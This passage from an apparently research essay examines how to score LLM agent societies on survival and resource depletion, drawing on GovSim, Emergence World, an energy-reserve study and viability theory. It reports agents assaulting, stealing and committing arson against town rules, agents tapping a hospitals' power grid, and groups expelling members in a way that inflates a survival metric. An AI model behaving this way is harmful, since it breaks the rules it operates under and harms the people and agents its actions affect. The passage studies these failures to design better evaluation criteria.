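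The program must also confirm that the run reached the horizon. On the standard lake, the Haiku 4.5 groups without laws lasted 2.6 rounds on average, and all five agents were still active whenever the lake collapsed because the runs were too short for anyone to starve. A condition that checked only $R = 0$ would give these groups a perfect score, even though they were the worst in that setting.

Under the strict condition, lengthening the horizon $T$ can only turn a pass into a fail. If revival cancels an end, a longer horizon can also turn a fail into a pass, because an agent that is down in round 12 may be up again in round 13. The verdict can then change repeatedly as $T$ increases, which is another reason to limit interruptions.

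### The removal loophole

Rehm's main measure, which he calls intact-community survival, combines the check on the horizon with the looser treatment of removal. With $m$ for the number of completed rounds, a run succeeds if

$$m = T \;\text{ and }\; R = 0.$$

"Intact" is a generous word for this. As he explains, the measure means "survival without uncontrolled starvation, not a numerically whole community". Five agents can vote out two of their number, and if the other three last 12 rounds without starving, the run counts as a success. The same run scored in two ways gives

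$$\frac{\text{founders alive}}{\text{founders not removed}} = \frac{3}{5-2} = 100\%, \qquad \frac{\text{founders alive}}{\text{founders}} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%.$$

Voting out four would still score 100% on the first calculation, and 20% on the second.

His experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, shows how often this matters. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models. After each round of fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short program. A checker runs the law on a copy of the world and returns any errors for repair. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round until the agents repeal it. Laws can change catch limits, fines, savings, a common treasury and membership. The checker rejects a catch limit that would starve an agent but lets a law expel agents as long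 as one remains. Expulsion is therefore the only lawful way to reduce the number of agents to feed, and intact-community survival does not record it.

Rehm used three environments. Under abundance, the lake's capacity stays at 100. Under duress, it falls to 65, which lowers the sustainable yield to 32.5 units. Five agents need 35, so they have to save in the early rounds. Under fatal scarcity, capacity falls to 56 and the yield to 28 units, enough for four agents. Rehm then varied fatal scarcity in three ways. In one, the models reasoned at length before proposing and deciding. In another, a dictator could enact laws without a vote. In the third, the treasury started with 100 units, which could be distributed only by law.

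| Condition | Intact-community survival | At least one alive at round 12 | Average number alive at round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance, no laws | 52.5% | 72.5% | 3.12 |
| Abundance, laws | 75.0% | 85.0% | 3.98 |
| Duress, no laws | 5.0% | 20.0% | 0.53 |
| Duress, laws | 5.0% | 22.5% | 0.62 |
| Fatal scarcity, no laws | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.45 |
| Fatal scarcity, laws | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.45 |
| Fatal scarcity, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.82 |
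| Fatal scarcity, laws and a dictator | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0.47 |
| Fatal scarcity, laws and a stocked treasury | 27.5% | 32.5% | 1.40 |

Under abundance, laws raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 30 out of 40. In matched pairs of runs, 12 did better with laws and 3 did worse. The p-value is 0.035 before correcting for Rehm's six comparisons and 0.211 after, so the evidence is encouraging but not firm. The loophole hardly matters here, because the figures for each model imply that at least 29 of the 30 successful groups with laws still had all five members.

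Under fatal scarcity, the wording of the survival condition matters a great deal. Extended reasoning and the stocked treasury each succeeded in 11 of 40 runs (27.5%). But all eleven successes with extended reasoning involved expelling members, while ten of the eleven with the treasury kept all five. If every founder has to survive, the success rates fall to 0% for extended reasoning and 25% for the treasury. Among runs with any survivors, groups with extended reasoning finished with an average of 2.2 agents, compared with 4.3 for groups with the treasury (last column of the table).

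The measure can even wrongly rank a group with fewer survivors above one with more. With a dictator, Qwen 3.5 122B scored 80% for intact-community survival, with an average of 1.8 agents alive at the end. In the same environment, Qwen 3.5 Flash with no laws scored 0%, with an average of 2.8 alive.

Dividing by the number of founders prevents a society from improving its score by shrinking. Five agents cannot all survive on 28 units a round unless they have saved enough beforehand, so a condition that requires all five to survive fails every group without those savings, whether it lost one member or five. Measuring the share of founders who survive distinguishes those cases. It still treats a group that expels one agent early the same as a group that lets one starve, and some people will think the first group behaved better (or worse).

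A better target for scarce conditions is the number of founders that the lake can support. If $Y$ is the sustainable yield of the lake when full, the condition is

$$\sum_{i \in F} a_{i,T} \;\ge\; \min\big(|F|,\; \lfloor Y/7 \rfloor\big),$$

which requires five survivors under abundance and four under fatal scarcity.

$Y$ should be calculated from a full lake rather than from whatever stock the agents have left. The only successful run with ordinary voting under fatal scarcity shows why. A group of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed a law, by three votes to two, whose preview expelled four of the five members, including the agent that wrote it. The law takes effect when the stock drops below 28 units, and it then leaves exactly one member. That was the right number for the lake at the time, because a stock below 28 yields less than 14 units a round, which can't feed two agents indefinitely.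 But a full lake would have fed four. If the target were computed at the moment of the vote, the expulsion of the other three would not count as a failure, even though the lake couldn't feed them only because of earlier overfishing.

Three of the four agents that this law would expel voted for it. Even so, counting removal as a failure only when the agent did not agree to it looks unsafe, because whoever writes the prompt could then decide whether the society passes. In a separate test, Rehm showed agents a fixed law that would expel them under fatal scarcity, and 34% of the votes were in favour. That figure rose to 91% with a note that praised sacrifice for the community and promised that it would bring reward, and fell to 2.5% with a note that told the agents to put their own survival first.

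Agents without such notes seldom agree to expulsions. Across the three environments with ordinary voting, 16.9% of all proposals were laws that would expel an agent named in the preview. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Rehm regards this reluctance as the main obstacle to survival under scarcity. The dictator runs only partly support that view, since every expulsion law took effect and still only 15% of the runs succeeded. Timing may partly explain this. All seven runs whose first expulsion came in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with only one in six when it came halfway through or later. These numbers are small, though, and groups that act early may be healthier to begin with. A measure that ignores expulsions treats the agents' reluctance purely as a defect, whereas one with founders in the denominator does so only when the expulsion would have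 saved more members than it removed.

### Survival alongside violence

A survival condition leaves out most of what the members do to each other, even with the founders in the denominator. The five towns in *Emergence World* had the same rules, roles and starting resources, and differed only in the models that ran the agents. The rules prohibited assault, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. The table gives the number of survivors and how often the agents used those tools.

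| Town | Alive after 15 days, out of 10 | Assaults, thefts and arson |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% of actions |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% of actions |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% of actions |
| All four models mixed | 3 | 237 in total |

The Claude and Gemini towns pass the strictest survival condition with identical scores, even though offences in the Gemini town accumulated at a nearly constant pace until the last day. Agents die only when they run out of energy or the others vote them out, so neighbours can punch an agent, rob it and set fire to its house for two weeks without affecting the survival score. The GPT-5-mini town had very little violence, but everyone died. Its agents never cast a vote, so they all died by running out of energy, although they could have earned credits or given them to each other.

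Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town. They say that repeated runs had the same general character, though the numbers varied. They also used the vendors' cheaper models, so the table does not show which company's agents are the most peaceful. But one violent town with no deaths and one quiet town with no survivors are enough to show that neither survival nor peace implies the other.

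The mixed town makes it harder to attribute the offences to the models alone. Offences made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but 0.4% in the mixed town. One Claude agent threatened a neighbour and stole from it twice after the neighbour had burned down the agent's home, while its counterpart in the all-Claude town committed no offences. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 offences, and seven of the ten residents did not survive to the end.

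A group can also harm outsiders and still meet a survival condition, and the harm can even improve its score. In the hardest setting of Mohammadi and Yavari, some groups of Qwen 2.5 72B agents were told in their prompt that they would feel guilty about using the hospitals' grid. These groups tapped it 20.8 times per run, and every agent survived. In other groups, each agent instead received a message about guilt after it tapped the grid, and a record of the episode was kept in its memory. Those groups tapped the grid 3.9 times per run, and 97.5% of the agents survived. With ten runs of four agents each, the difference in survival is one agent, but it ranks the first set of groups higher on survival alone.

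## Writing the non-depletion condition for one shared resource

Agents can stay alive for some time by using up the stock they depend on, so the survival condition needs a companion. GovSim's rules suggest an obvious one. The lake collapses when the stock falls below 5, so a designer could require

$$\forall t \le T:\quad S_t \ge 5.$$

This check is too weak. Suppose five agents without savings start with 69 units in the lake and fish as little as they can, taking 35 units a round. The stock at the start of each round is then 69, 68, 66, 62, 54, 38 and 6. All seven stocks pass the check, but 6 units can't feed five agents, so somebody starves in the seventh round, and the agents could not have prevented it.

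With one more fish at the start, they could have continued forever. From a stock of 70, they take 35 and leave 35, which doubles back to 70. The floor is therefore the solution of

$$2(S - 35) = S, \qquad\text{which is } S = 70.$$

When the lake is below 70 units, the shortfall doubles every round, because a lake $d$ units short has $2(70 - d - 35) = 70 - 2d$ units in the next round. A small shortfall therefore stays small for several rounds and then grows very fast.

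The figure of 70 depends on the agents as well as the fish. A floor of 5 was enough in the original GovSim because agents needed no food and could stop fishing at any stock of 5 or more until the lake recovered. If every agent has to eat, each one adds 14 units to the floor, and the other requirements discussed earlier raise it further.

| What every round must provide | Total catch | Lowest stock that can provide it indefinitely |
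|---|---|---|
| Food for four agents | 28 | 56 |
| Food for five agents | 35 | 70 |
| Food for five agents and 2 units for each owner | 45 | 90 |
| Food for five agents, with 60 units left in the water for the herons | 35 | 95 |
| Food for seven agents | 49 | 98 |
| Food for eight agents | 56 | None, since 112 exceeds the lake's capacity |

Savings would lower the stock the agents need. If each of the five agents has 2 units saved, a lake of 60 units is enough, because they can catch 5 each, eat their savings, and leave 35 to grow back to 70. For a stock between 35 and 70, five agents with equal savings can continue indefinitely if the stock and their savings add up to at least 70.

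Who holds the savings also matters. If five agents hold 4 units each, a lake of 50 can recover to 70 in one round. If one agent holds all 20 units and can't give any away, its savings replace only its own meals, and the stock falls from 50 to 44, then 32, then 6. A program checking a fishery with savings therefore has to track the stock and each agent's savings, six numbers in all.

### Viable states

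The general theory behind the figure of 70 is viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book. It studies which states allow a system to stay within given limits forever. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, give a version for fisheries that move in discrete steps. Let $x_t$ be the state at the start of round $t$, $u_t$ what the agents do in that round, and $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ the rule that produces the next state. Let $D$ contain every acceptable combination of state and action. A state is viable if some sequence of actions keeps the system inside $D$ from then on, and the set of all viable states is

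$$V = \{x_1 : \exists\, u_1, u_2, \dots \text{ such that } (x_t, u_t) \in D \text{ for all } t \ge 1\}.$$

Aubin calls $V$ the viability kernel. In the fishery without savings, $x_t$ is the stock, $u_t$ is the total catch, and $D$ requires the catch to be at least 35 and at most the stock. The viable states are then the stocks from 70 to 100, and the non-depletion condition becomes $x_t \in V$ in every round.

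A program can find $V$ by working backwards. It starts with $V_0$, the states that are acceptable right now, and repeatedly removes those that cannot lead to a state still on the list:

$$V_{k+1} = \{x \in V_k : \exists\, u \text{ with } (x,u) \in D \text{ and } f(x,u) \in V_k\}.$$

With whole fish, the lowest stock on the list starts at 35, which is enough for one meal each. Six sweeps raise it to 53, 62, 66, 68, 69 and then 70, and the next sweep removes nothing. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues show that once a sweep changes nothing, the list is exactly $V$. Each intermediate list $V_k$ contains the stocks that can feed everyone for at least $k+1$ rounds. For example, the sixth sweep removes a stock of 69, so it can feed five agents for six rounds.

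If a quantity varies continuously, the program has to pick a grid of values and approximate everything between them. Suppose it stores only every third value of the stock and rounds to the nearest one. If the lake's stock falls from 69 to 68, the program rounds it back to 69 and wrongly classifies 69 as viable. According to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), the standard grid algorithm generally includes some states that are not viable, though their proportion falls as the grid becomes finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) proposes a method that, on any grid, may exclude viable states but never includes non-viable ones. This is the better kind of error for a criterion, because including a non-viable state would pass a society that is certain to fail.

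Finer grids require a lot of computation. With 100 values per variable, a lake alone has 100 states to check, and adding five savings accounts raises that to a trillion. Brias, Mathias and Deffuant (2016), in *Accelerating viability kernel computation with CUDA architecture*, ran the computation up to 20 times faster on graphics processors, which made problems with four to seven variables easier to solve. But at 100 values each, every extra variable multiplies the work by at least 100, and models that track fish by age often have more than ten variables, according to *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020).

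There are ways around this for some problems. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of two-species models, a single sweep gives the full answer if both species can stay at or above their minimum levels under the minimum catches. A program that has only recorded transitions, without access to the rules, can learn approximations of the shrinking lists with the method in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

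Leaving variables out reduces the computation but can make the condition invalid. *Is a management framework based on spawning-stock biomass indicators sustainable?* (De Lara, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) tested a rule that the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea used for its fishing advice. Under the rule, the Council checked that the total weight of mature fish was above a limit and then recommended a level of fishing that would keep it there for another year.

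For northern hake, no limit is high enough to make this rule safe. A population made up mostly of very old fish can pass this year and fall below the limit next year even if nobody fishes, because young hake do not breed in their first year. For anchovy in the Bay of Biscay, which breed early, the rule works if at least 1,312 million young fish join the stock each year. In 2002 the lowest number on record was 3,964 million, well above that threshold, but in 2004 it fell to 696 million. When agents live partly on savings, a floor on the lake's stock alone has the same defect as the hake rule, because it omits the savings that help determine whether they can continue.

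### Maximum sustainable yield as a target

Real populations seldom double until they hit a fixed ceiling. A common alternative is logistic growth, in which a stock $S$ with capacity $K$ and growth rate $r$ gains

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

in each round. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and slow again when the water is crowded. It peaks at $S = K/2$, where the gain is $rK/4$. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest constant catch that people could take forever. For $K = 100$ and $r = 1$, it is 25 units from a stock of 50. (In the running example, where the stock doubles, the largest sustainable catch comes from a full lake.)

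At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development, governments pledged to restore fish stocks to the level that produces this yield. This target is risky. Suppose a group that needs 25 units a round starts with a stock of 45 instead of 50. The stock then grows by 24.75 units, slightly less than the group needs. After 12 rounds the stock is still about 39, so a short run would not reveal the problem, but before round 24 the stock can no longer supply 25 units.

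*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues, 2011) summarises other criticisms of the calculation, which go back to the biologist Peter Larkin in 1977. The calculation treats a species as one mass of fish, ignoring their ages and the other species around them, and assumes the stock is in equilibrium. De Lara and colleagues instead propose guaranteed minimum catches, which people maintain by adjusting what they take as the stock changes. They regard the highest such minimum as a "crisis limit" rather than a target, since a group that needs that much has no margin left.

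The stock that gives the maximum yield is also the wrong minimum for a group with modest needs. If the group needs only 16 units, a stock of 20 is enough, because it grows by 16. A criterion that required a stock of 50 would fail this group even though it could keep taking 16 units forever.

Catching more than the maximum yield in one round need not be a mistake either. Gupta and colleagues, whose simulated resource also grows logistically, measure efficiency as the catch divided by the catch that keeps the stock at its most productive level, and they take a value above 1 as a sign of harvesting that leads to collapse. But a group that starts with a full stock of 100 can take 50 in the first round and 25 in every later one. Its average efficiency over 12 rounds is about 1.08, yet checking the stock would correctly show no collapse, because it stays at 50 indefinitely.

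### The last round

GovSim's measures use the stock at the start of each round, so they don't reflect how the final catch changes it. Suppose five agents take 10 units each for eleven rounds and 20 each in round 12, which empties the lake. This run still gets a perfect score on every measure. Survival time is 12, because the lake was full when round 12 began. The total catch is 650, so efficiency is 100%. All agents caught the same amount, so equality is 1. Over-usage is zero, because no single agent took more than 50 units at once.

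Adding a condition on the stock after the run fixes this. The program applies the growth rule once more and requires

$$S_{T+1} \ge 70,$$

or, in general, $x_{T+1} \in V$. From a full lake, this allows a final catch of up to 65 units, so a moderate feast is still possible. A designer who wants the agents to leave the lake as they found it can require $S_{T+1} \ge S_1$ instead.

In the fishery without savings, this one check at the end replaces all the earlier ones. If everyone ate in round $t$, the total catch $H_t$ was at least 35, so

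$$2(S_t - H_t) \ge 70 \;\Rightarrow\; S_t \ge 35 + H_t \ge 70.$$

If the lake is healthy at the end, it was therefore healthy in every earlier round. This argument fails once agents can live on savings, and the program then has to check the full state.

The end condition belongs in criteria for societies that are supposed to continue, where the 12 rounds are only a sample. In some deployments the world does end after round 12, and using up the resource in that round harms nobody. If a company gives its agents a fixed computing budget for one project, for example, leaving half of it unused may be a waste. Hiding the last round's number from the agents makes them less likely to deliberately use up the resource at the end (Borah's king knew which month was the last), but the check is still needed because agents can also run a resource down without thinking about the end.

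### Four agents and an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which language-model agents begin to deplete a shared resource. Four copies of one model play households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. Each has a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, a night-time demand of 10 kWh and its own battery. To meet demand that its battery doesn't cover, an agent can draw on a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full and grows logistically. It can also contribute to the reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand. If the reserve runs short, the agent has to buy expensive power from the grid.

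Each agent receives a prompt with an instruction to keep its own supply going and a warning that heavy use of the reserve lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The prompt includes no request to cooperate. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

Together the agents need 11 kWh a night beyond what they generate. The experiment keeps this fixed and changes how fast the reserve grows, so as to vary the demand-to-yield ratio

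$$\rho = \frac{\text{total demand on the reserve}}{rK/4}.$$

At $\rho = 0.8$, the reserve can replace up to 13.75 kWh a round. At $\rho = 1.2$, it can replace only 9.17. The main measure is the reserve gap, which is the average proportion by which the reserve falls short of its most productive level. If $S_t$ is now the reserve at the end of round $t$ and $M_t$ is half of the capacity at that time, then

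$$R_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\max(0,\; M_t - S_t)}{M_t}.$$

The table gives the average over ten runs. In the last column, the models reasoned at greater length before acting.

| Model | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 1.0$ | $\rho = 1.1$ | $\rho = 1.2$ | $\rho = 1.2$, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
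| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

All three models preserve the reserve when demand is no greater than its peak growth, and all three deplete it when demand is higher. Slow growth doesn't explain this, because the gaps were even larger, from 0.63 to 0.72, when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made the reserve grow quickly and raised demand to keep $\rho$ at 1.2. More reasoning helped Gemini a lot but made no clear difference to the other two.

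At $\rho = 1.2$, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, depending on the model, but took much longer to run out. In 29 of the 30 runs the reserve was practically empty at some point, which first happened on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. Between 93% and 99% of the power that agents had to buy from the grid was bought in rounds 13 to 24. A 12-round test that measured only unmet demand would therefore have missed nearly all of the damage, even though the reserve was already declining.

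The reserve gap detects this decline, but it is a poor pass-or-fail condition by itself. A reserve that stays 20% below its most productive level for all 24 rounds scores 0.2, about the same as one that is at that level for 19 rounds and empty for the last five. A reserve below that level can also be sustainable. At $\rho = 1.2$, ignoring wear on the storage, a group that limited its draws to 8 kWh could hold the reserve at about 19 kWh forever. Its gap would be 0.36, the same as the Grok groups scored at $\rho = 1.1$.

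Whether the depletion was avoidable depends on which demands the designer treats as needs. At $\rho = 1.2$, no policy can supply all 11 kWh indefinitely from a reserve that regrows by at most 9.17. If the criterion counts the full demand as a need, there are no viable states and the agents could not have succeeded. But each agent can switch off up to 3 kWh, and on these figures, switching off about half a kilowatt-hour each per night would be enough to prevent depletion. This choice about needs is harder to see in the fishery example because the requirement there is fixed at 7 units.

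Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues allow such cuts and calculate what a planner would do. The planner chooses one policy for all four agents, with fixed fractions for how much to contribute, switch off and request, to give the whole group the best service over time. Each round's service counts 95% as much as the previous round's. Under this policy, the reserve gap is zero in every condition in the table, so the agents could have avoided depletion.

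A second calculation lets each agent pursue only its own service. These agents also preserve the reserve at the same weight of 95%, but they deplete it at 90%, with gaps of 0.356 at $\rho = 1.1$ and 0.582 at $\rho = 1.2$, close to the worst results of the real models. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the real models' results. The models behaved as if they were impatient, but the researchers don't conclude that they are, since poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve grows could produce the same behavior.

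### Separating avoidable from unavoidable depletion

A condition that only detects an empty lake treats a group that ruined a full lake the same as a group that started with a hopeless one. Viable states allow a program to tell them apart:

- If $x_1 \notin V$, the group could not have met the conditions, and its failure says little about its conduct.
- If $x_1 \in V$ and the state later leaves $V$ through the agents' own actions, the depletion was avoidable, and the program can name the round in which it became certain.

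The group from the survival section that caught 51 units every round emptied the lake in round 6, but the decisive catch came in round 5. The stock was 70 at the start of that round, and the agents could still have kept fishing forever by cutting their catch to 35.

Outside events need separate treatment. If a disease cuts the stock from 80 to 60 overnight, applying the growth rule to the last catch can show that the agents had left enough. The program could still require a margin for bad luck. For example, if the fish sometimes multiply by only 1.8 instead of doubling, the floor that protects five agents through any number of bad rounds is 78.75.

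Proving that depletion was avoidable is easier than proving that it was unavoidable. One working policy is enough to prove it was avoidable, so it doesn't matter that the energy planner considered only fixed fractions. If the planner had found no working policy, one that reacts to the state of the reserve might still have worked. To prove that depletion was unavoidable, a program has to rule out every policy. The backward sweeps do this, and any state that an exact sweep removes is certain to fail.

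Even then, "avoidable" means that the group could have avoided depletion. The planner controls all four agents, whereas each real agent controlled only itself and could not talk to the others. One careful agent among three greedy ones can't save the reserve, so the finding is a fair criticism of the society but not necessarily of each member.

Ocaña Anaya and colleagues applied the same test to anchovy and hake off Peru for the years 1971 to 1981, during which the anchovy collapsed. They required minimum stocks of 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake, and minimum yearly catches of 2 million and 5,000 tonnes. In their model, the fishery was in a viable state in 1971 and below the required stocks in every later year, so better management could have prevented the modelled collapse. This is weaker evidence about the real fishery, because the model has only two species and no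 random variation, while El Niño can change conditions in the region abruptly. A simulated society doesn't have this problem, because the model is the society being tested.

Whether a failure was avoidable can also depend on when it happened. Martinet, Thébaud and Doyen (2007), in *Defining viable recovery paths toward sustainable fisheries*, studied the fishery for Norway lobster in the Bay of Biscay. Their conditions were a stock of at least 5,000 tonnes, a fleet of at least 100 boats that could change by no more than ten a year, and a yearly profit of at least €130,000 per boat. They estimate that in 1994 the stock was about 14,000 tonnes but profits were only €78,000 per boat. That state was not viable, because no decision could have met all the conditions at that point. The fishery entered the viable set in 1996, so its failure to meet the profit condition after that was avoidable.

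When failure is unavoidable, a criterion can still measure how well the group limited it. Martinet and colleagues use the smallest possible number of periods that breach the conditions. If agents in our fishery could survive a poor meal, five of them could bring a lake of 60 back to 70 by catching 5 units each for one round, so the minimum would be one round. If a missed meal is fatal, the smallest possible number of agents lost is a better measure. A lake of 60 can support four agents without savings, so the group must lose one of its five agents but can avoid losing more.

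The size of the margin also matters. In Rehm's fatal-scarcity setting, the lake's capacity falls to 56 units, which is also the floor for four agents. Without savings, four agents can survive only if the lake is full at the start of every round and they never take more fish than they need. Depletion is still avoidable by the definition above, but a group that fails in this setting has made a much smaller mistake than one that empties a lake with a capacity of 100.

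## Several resources and later members: what sustainability indicators offer

Besides a lake, an agent society may depend on other resources it can run down, such as batteries, computing credits or a shared memory. In the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), an independent expert group proposes measures of progress to use alongside GDP. The report groups the stocks that human societies depend on into five kinds of capital: produced, human, social, institutional and natural. When one stock grows while another shrinks, somebody has to decide whether the gain makes up for the loss.

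Economists have two standard answers to whether growth in one stock can make up for a decline in another. Under weak sustainability, it can, as long as the total value of all the stocks doesn't fall. Under strong sustainability, some stocks have no replacement, so each of those needs its own minimum level.

### Total wealth must not fall

Let $K_{i,t}$ be the amount of stock $i$ at the start of round $t$, and $p_i$ its price in some common unit. The weak test is

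$$W_t = \sum_i p_i K_{i,t}, \qquad W_{t+1} \ge W_t.$$

The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) applies this test to countries, using inflation-adjusted wealth per person. Wealth here includes factories, roads, forests, fish, fossil fuels, the labour force and net foreign assets. The UN Environment Programme publishes a similar total called inclusive wealth.

Hartwick's rule, which the economist John Hartwick proposed in 1977, gives the borderline case. A society that is using up a resource should invest all of the resource's rent (roughly, what it sells for minus the cost of extracting it) in produced capital, so that

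$$\sum_i p_i\,(K_{i,t+1} - K_{i,t}) = 0.$$

Consumption can then stay level forever, but only if produced capital can substitute for the resource well enough. A yearly statistic called adjusted net saving measures whether a country is maintaining its wealth. It starts with gross saving, subtracts wear on produced capital, the depletion of natural resources and damage from pollution, and adds spending on education. A negative figure means the country is using up its wealth.

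We can try the weak test on the fishery by giving the group that caught 51 units every round a second stock, batteries. The five agents now eat 35 of those units and trade the other 16 to an outside buyer for 16 batteries. The buyer never sells fish. Suppose the designer values a fish in the lake at 1 credit and a battery at 2.

| Start of round | Fish in the lake | Batteries | Total wealth in credits |
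|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 98 | 16 | 130 |
| 3 | 94 | 32 | 158 |
| 4 | 86 | 48 | 182 |
| 5 | 70 | 64 | 198 |
| 6 | 38 | 80 | 198 |

Wealth nearly doubles and never falls, so the society passes the weak test in every round. It fails the strong test in round 6, when the lake is below the floor of 70. The agents can eat once more, which leaves 3 fish, and in round 7 an agent starves even though the group has 80 batteries. The catch that led to this, in round 5, follows Hartwick's rule exactly, since the group loses 32 credits' worth of fish and gains 32 credits' worth of batteries.

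The weak test can be right about cases like this. If the buyer also sold fish, at one battery each, the agents could buy 35 in round 6 and take none from the lake. They would start round 7 with 76 fish and 45 batteries, and could go on indefinitely. The two tests therefore differ over whether one stock can substitute for the other, which is a factual question. Economists have to estimate the answer for a country, but the designer of a simulated society can look it up in the rules.

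### A floor for each critical stock

If $C$ is the set of stocks without a replacement and $F_i$ is the floor for stock $i$, the strong test is

$$\forall i \in C,\;\forall t:\quad K_{i,t} \ge F_i.$$

When the stocks affect one another, the designer has to set the floors together, as a set of viable states. In the mid-twentieth century, the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed an early version of such a floor, the safe minimum standard, which keeps a living resource out of the zone from which it might not recover. Later versions let a society go below the standard when meeting it would cost too much. That exception is sensible policy but hard to write as a condition for a program.

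Planetary boundaries apply the same idea to the whole Earth. The United Nations group describes them as scientifically identified limits within which humanity can safely operate and beyond which the risk of irreparable damage is high. It wants countries to track these limits alongside their capital, because growth in other kinds of wealth can hide the loss of nature. The group calls this a "sustainability mirage", and the society with 80 batteries is a small example of it.

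Floors can also be too strict. A floor under every stock would stop agents from spending batteries on anything, and the group that could have bought its food would fail a floor of 70 fish. It seems best to set floors only for stocks that have no replacement and to apply the weak test to the rest. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) uses a similar approach for human societies, as do the flourishing metrics described earlier.

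### Where the prices come from

The weak test passed the doomed group because it priced fish too cheaply. In theory, the right price of a stock is what one more unit would add to the welfare $V$ that the society can expect from now on:

$$p_i = \frac{\partial V}{\partial K_i}.$$

This price depends on how much is left, so no fixed price fits every fish. If five agents want only their meals, the hundredth fish is worth nothing to them, because a lake of 99 fills up again anyway. The seventieth fish is worth a great deal, because the group can eat forever with 70 fish but for only six rounds with 69.

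A better fixed price would still have helped here. Suppose a fish in the lake counts for as much as one battery, which is what it fetches once caught. If the group catches $H_t$ and the lake stays below capacity, total wealth, counted in batteries, changes by

$$(S_{t+1} - S_t) + (H_t - 35) = S_t - H_t - 35.$$

This is negative exactly when the next stock will be below 70. Wealth over the six rounds is then 100, 114, 126, 134, 134 and 118, so the weak test fails in the same round as the strong one. The two tests happen to agree because of the doubling rule, and other resources would need other prices.

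A designer with a simulator can estimate $p_i$ by adding a unit to a stock and rerunning the society. The estimate depends on who sets the catches. If five greedy agents will empty the lake this round, an extra fish at a stock of 69 adds only one fish to the catch, whereas a careful planner can turn it into any number of future meals.

The obvious alternative is to use the prices at which the agents trade. National accounts do much the same, and Onder and Van Rompaey (2024), in *Integrating Ecosystem Assets in the World Bank's Changing Wealth of Nations Program*, describe traditional capital measures that rely on observed market prices or on estimates of what an exchange would have fetched. But agents' prices can go wrong in several ways:

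- Nobody owns the fish in the water, so nobody trades them. Only caught fish have a price, and an agent that takes one pays nothing for the two that would have replaced it.
- Agents who know that round 12 is the last will put no value on whatever is left afterwards. At their prices, an empty lake is no loss.
- An agent that is starving and has no credits can't bid, so its need has no effect on the price.
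- Two agents can sell each other the same battery for 10 credits. If the program values all 80 batteries at the latest price, the group's recorded wealth in round 6 jumps from 198 to 838 credits.

Honest prices cause trouble too, because they rise as a stock runs out. Suppose the price of a fish goes from 1 credit to 4 as the lake falls from 70 to 38. The lake's value then more than doubles, and total wealth rises from 198 to 312 credits while the society is destroying its food supply. The World Bank deals with this by measuring wealth in real terms. A standard way of doing so, the Törnqvist index, averages the growth of each stock, weighted by its share $s_i$ of total value in the two periods:

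$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_i \frac{s_{i,t} + s_{i,t+1}}{2}\,\ln\frac{K_{i,t+1}}{K_{i,t}}.$$

With the same numbers, real wealth falls by 12%. Higher fish prices now count against the society because they give more weight to the shrinking stock. But the index still depends on sound prices, and it would not stop the two agents with their battery.

Ruan expects advanced AI to make prices less informative in human economies as well. An abundant digital good may cost almost nothing yet benefit people immensely, and AI systems may create the wants they then satisfy. The second problem already applies to agents whose wants come from a prompt, so changing the prompt can change prices even if the lake stays the same.

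McLaughlin, Ducoing and Hanley (2024), in *Challenges of wealth-based sustainability metrics*, compared how the World Bank and the UN Environment Programme estimate changes in wealth and found important inconsistencies. A designer who reports a society's wealth should therefore also publish the prices used to calculate it.

### Members who arrive after the horizon

Wealth per person, the World Bank's measure, can be misleading when membership changes. The five agents with 198 credits have 39.6 each. If two starve and the total stays the same, the three survivors have 66 each, and the society appears to be getting richer. Dividing by everyone who has ever joined avoids this, and the survival condition should keep the founders in its denominator for the same reason.

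A harder question is how much the members of later rounds should count. Let $u_t$ be the welfare of the society in round $t$. The usual method in economics is discounting, which gives each round a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the weight of the one before:

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{\,t-1} u_t, \qquad 0 < \delta < 1.$$

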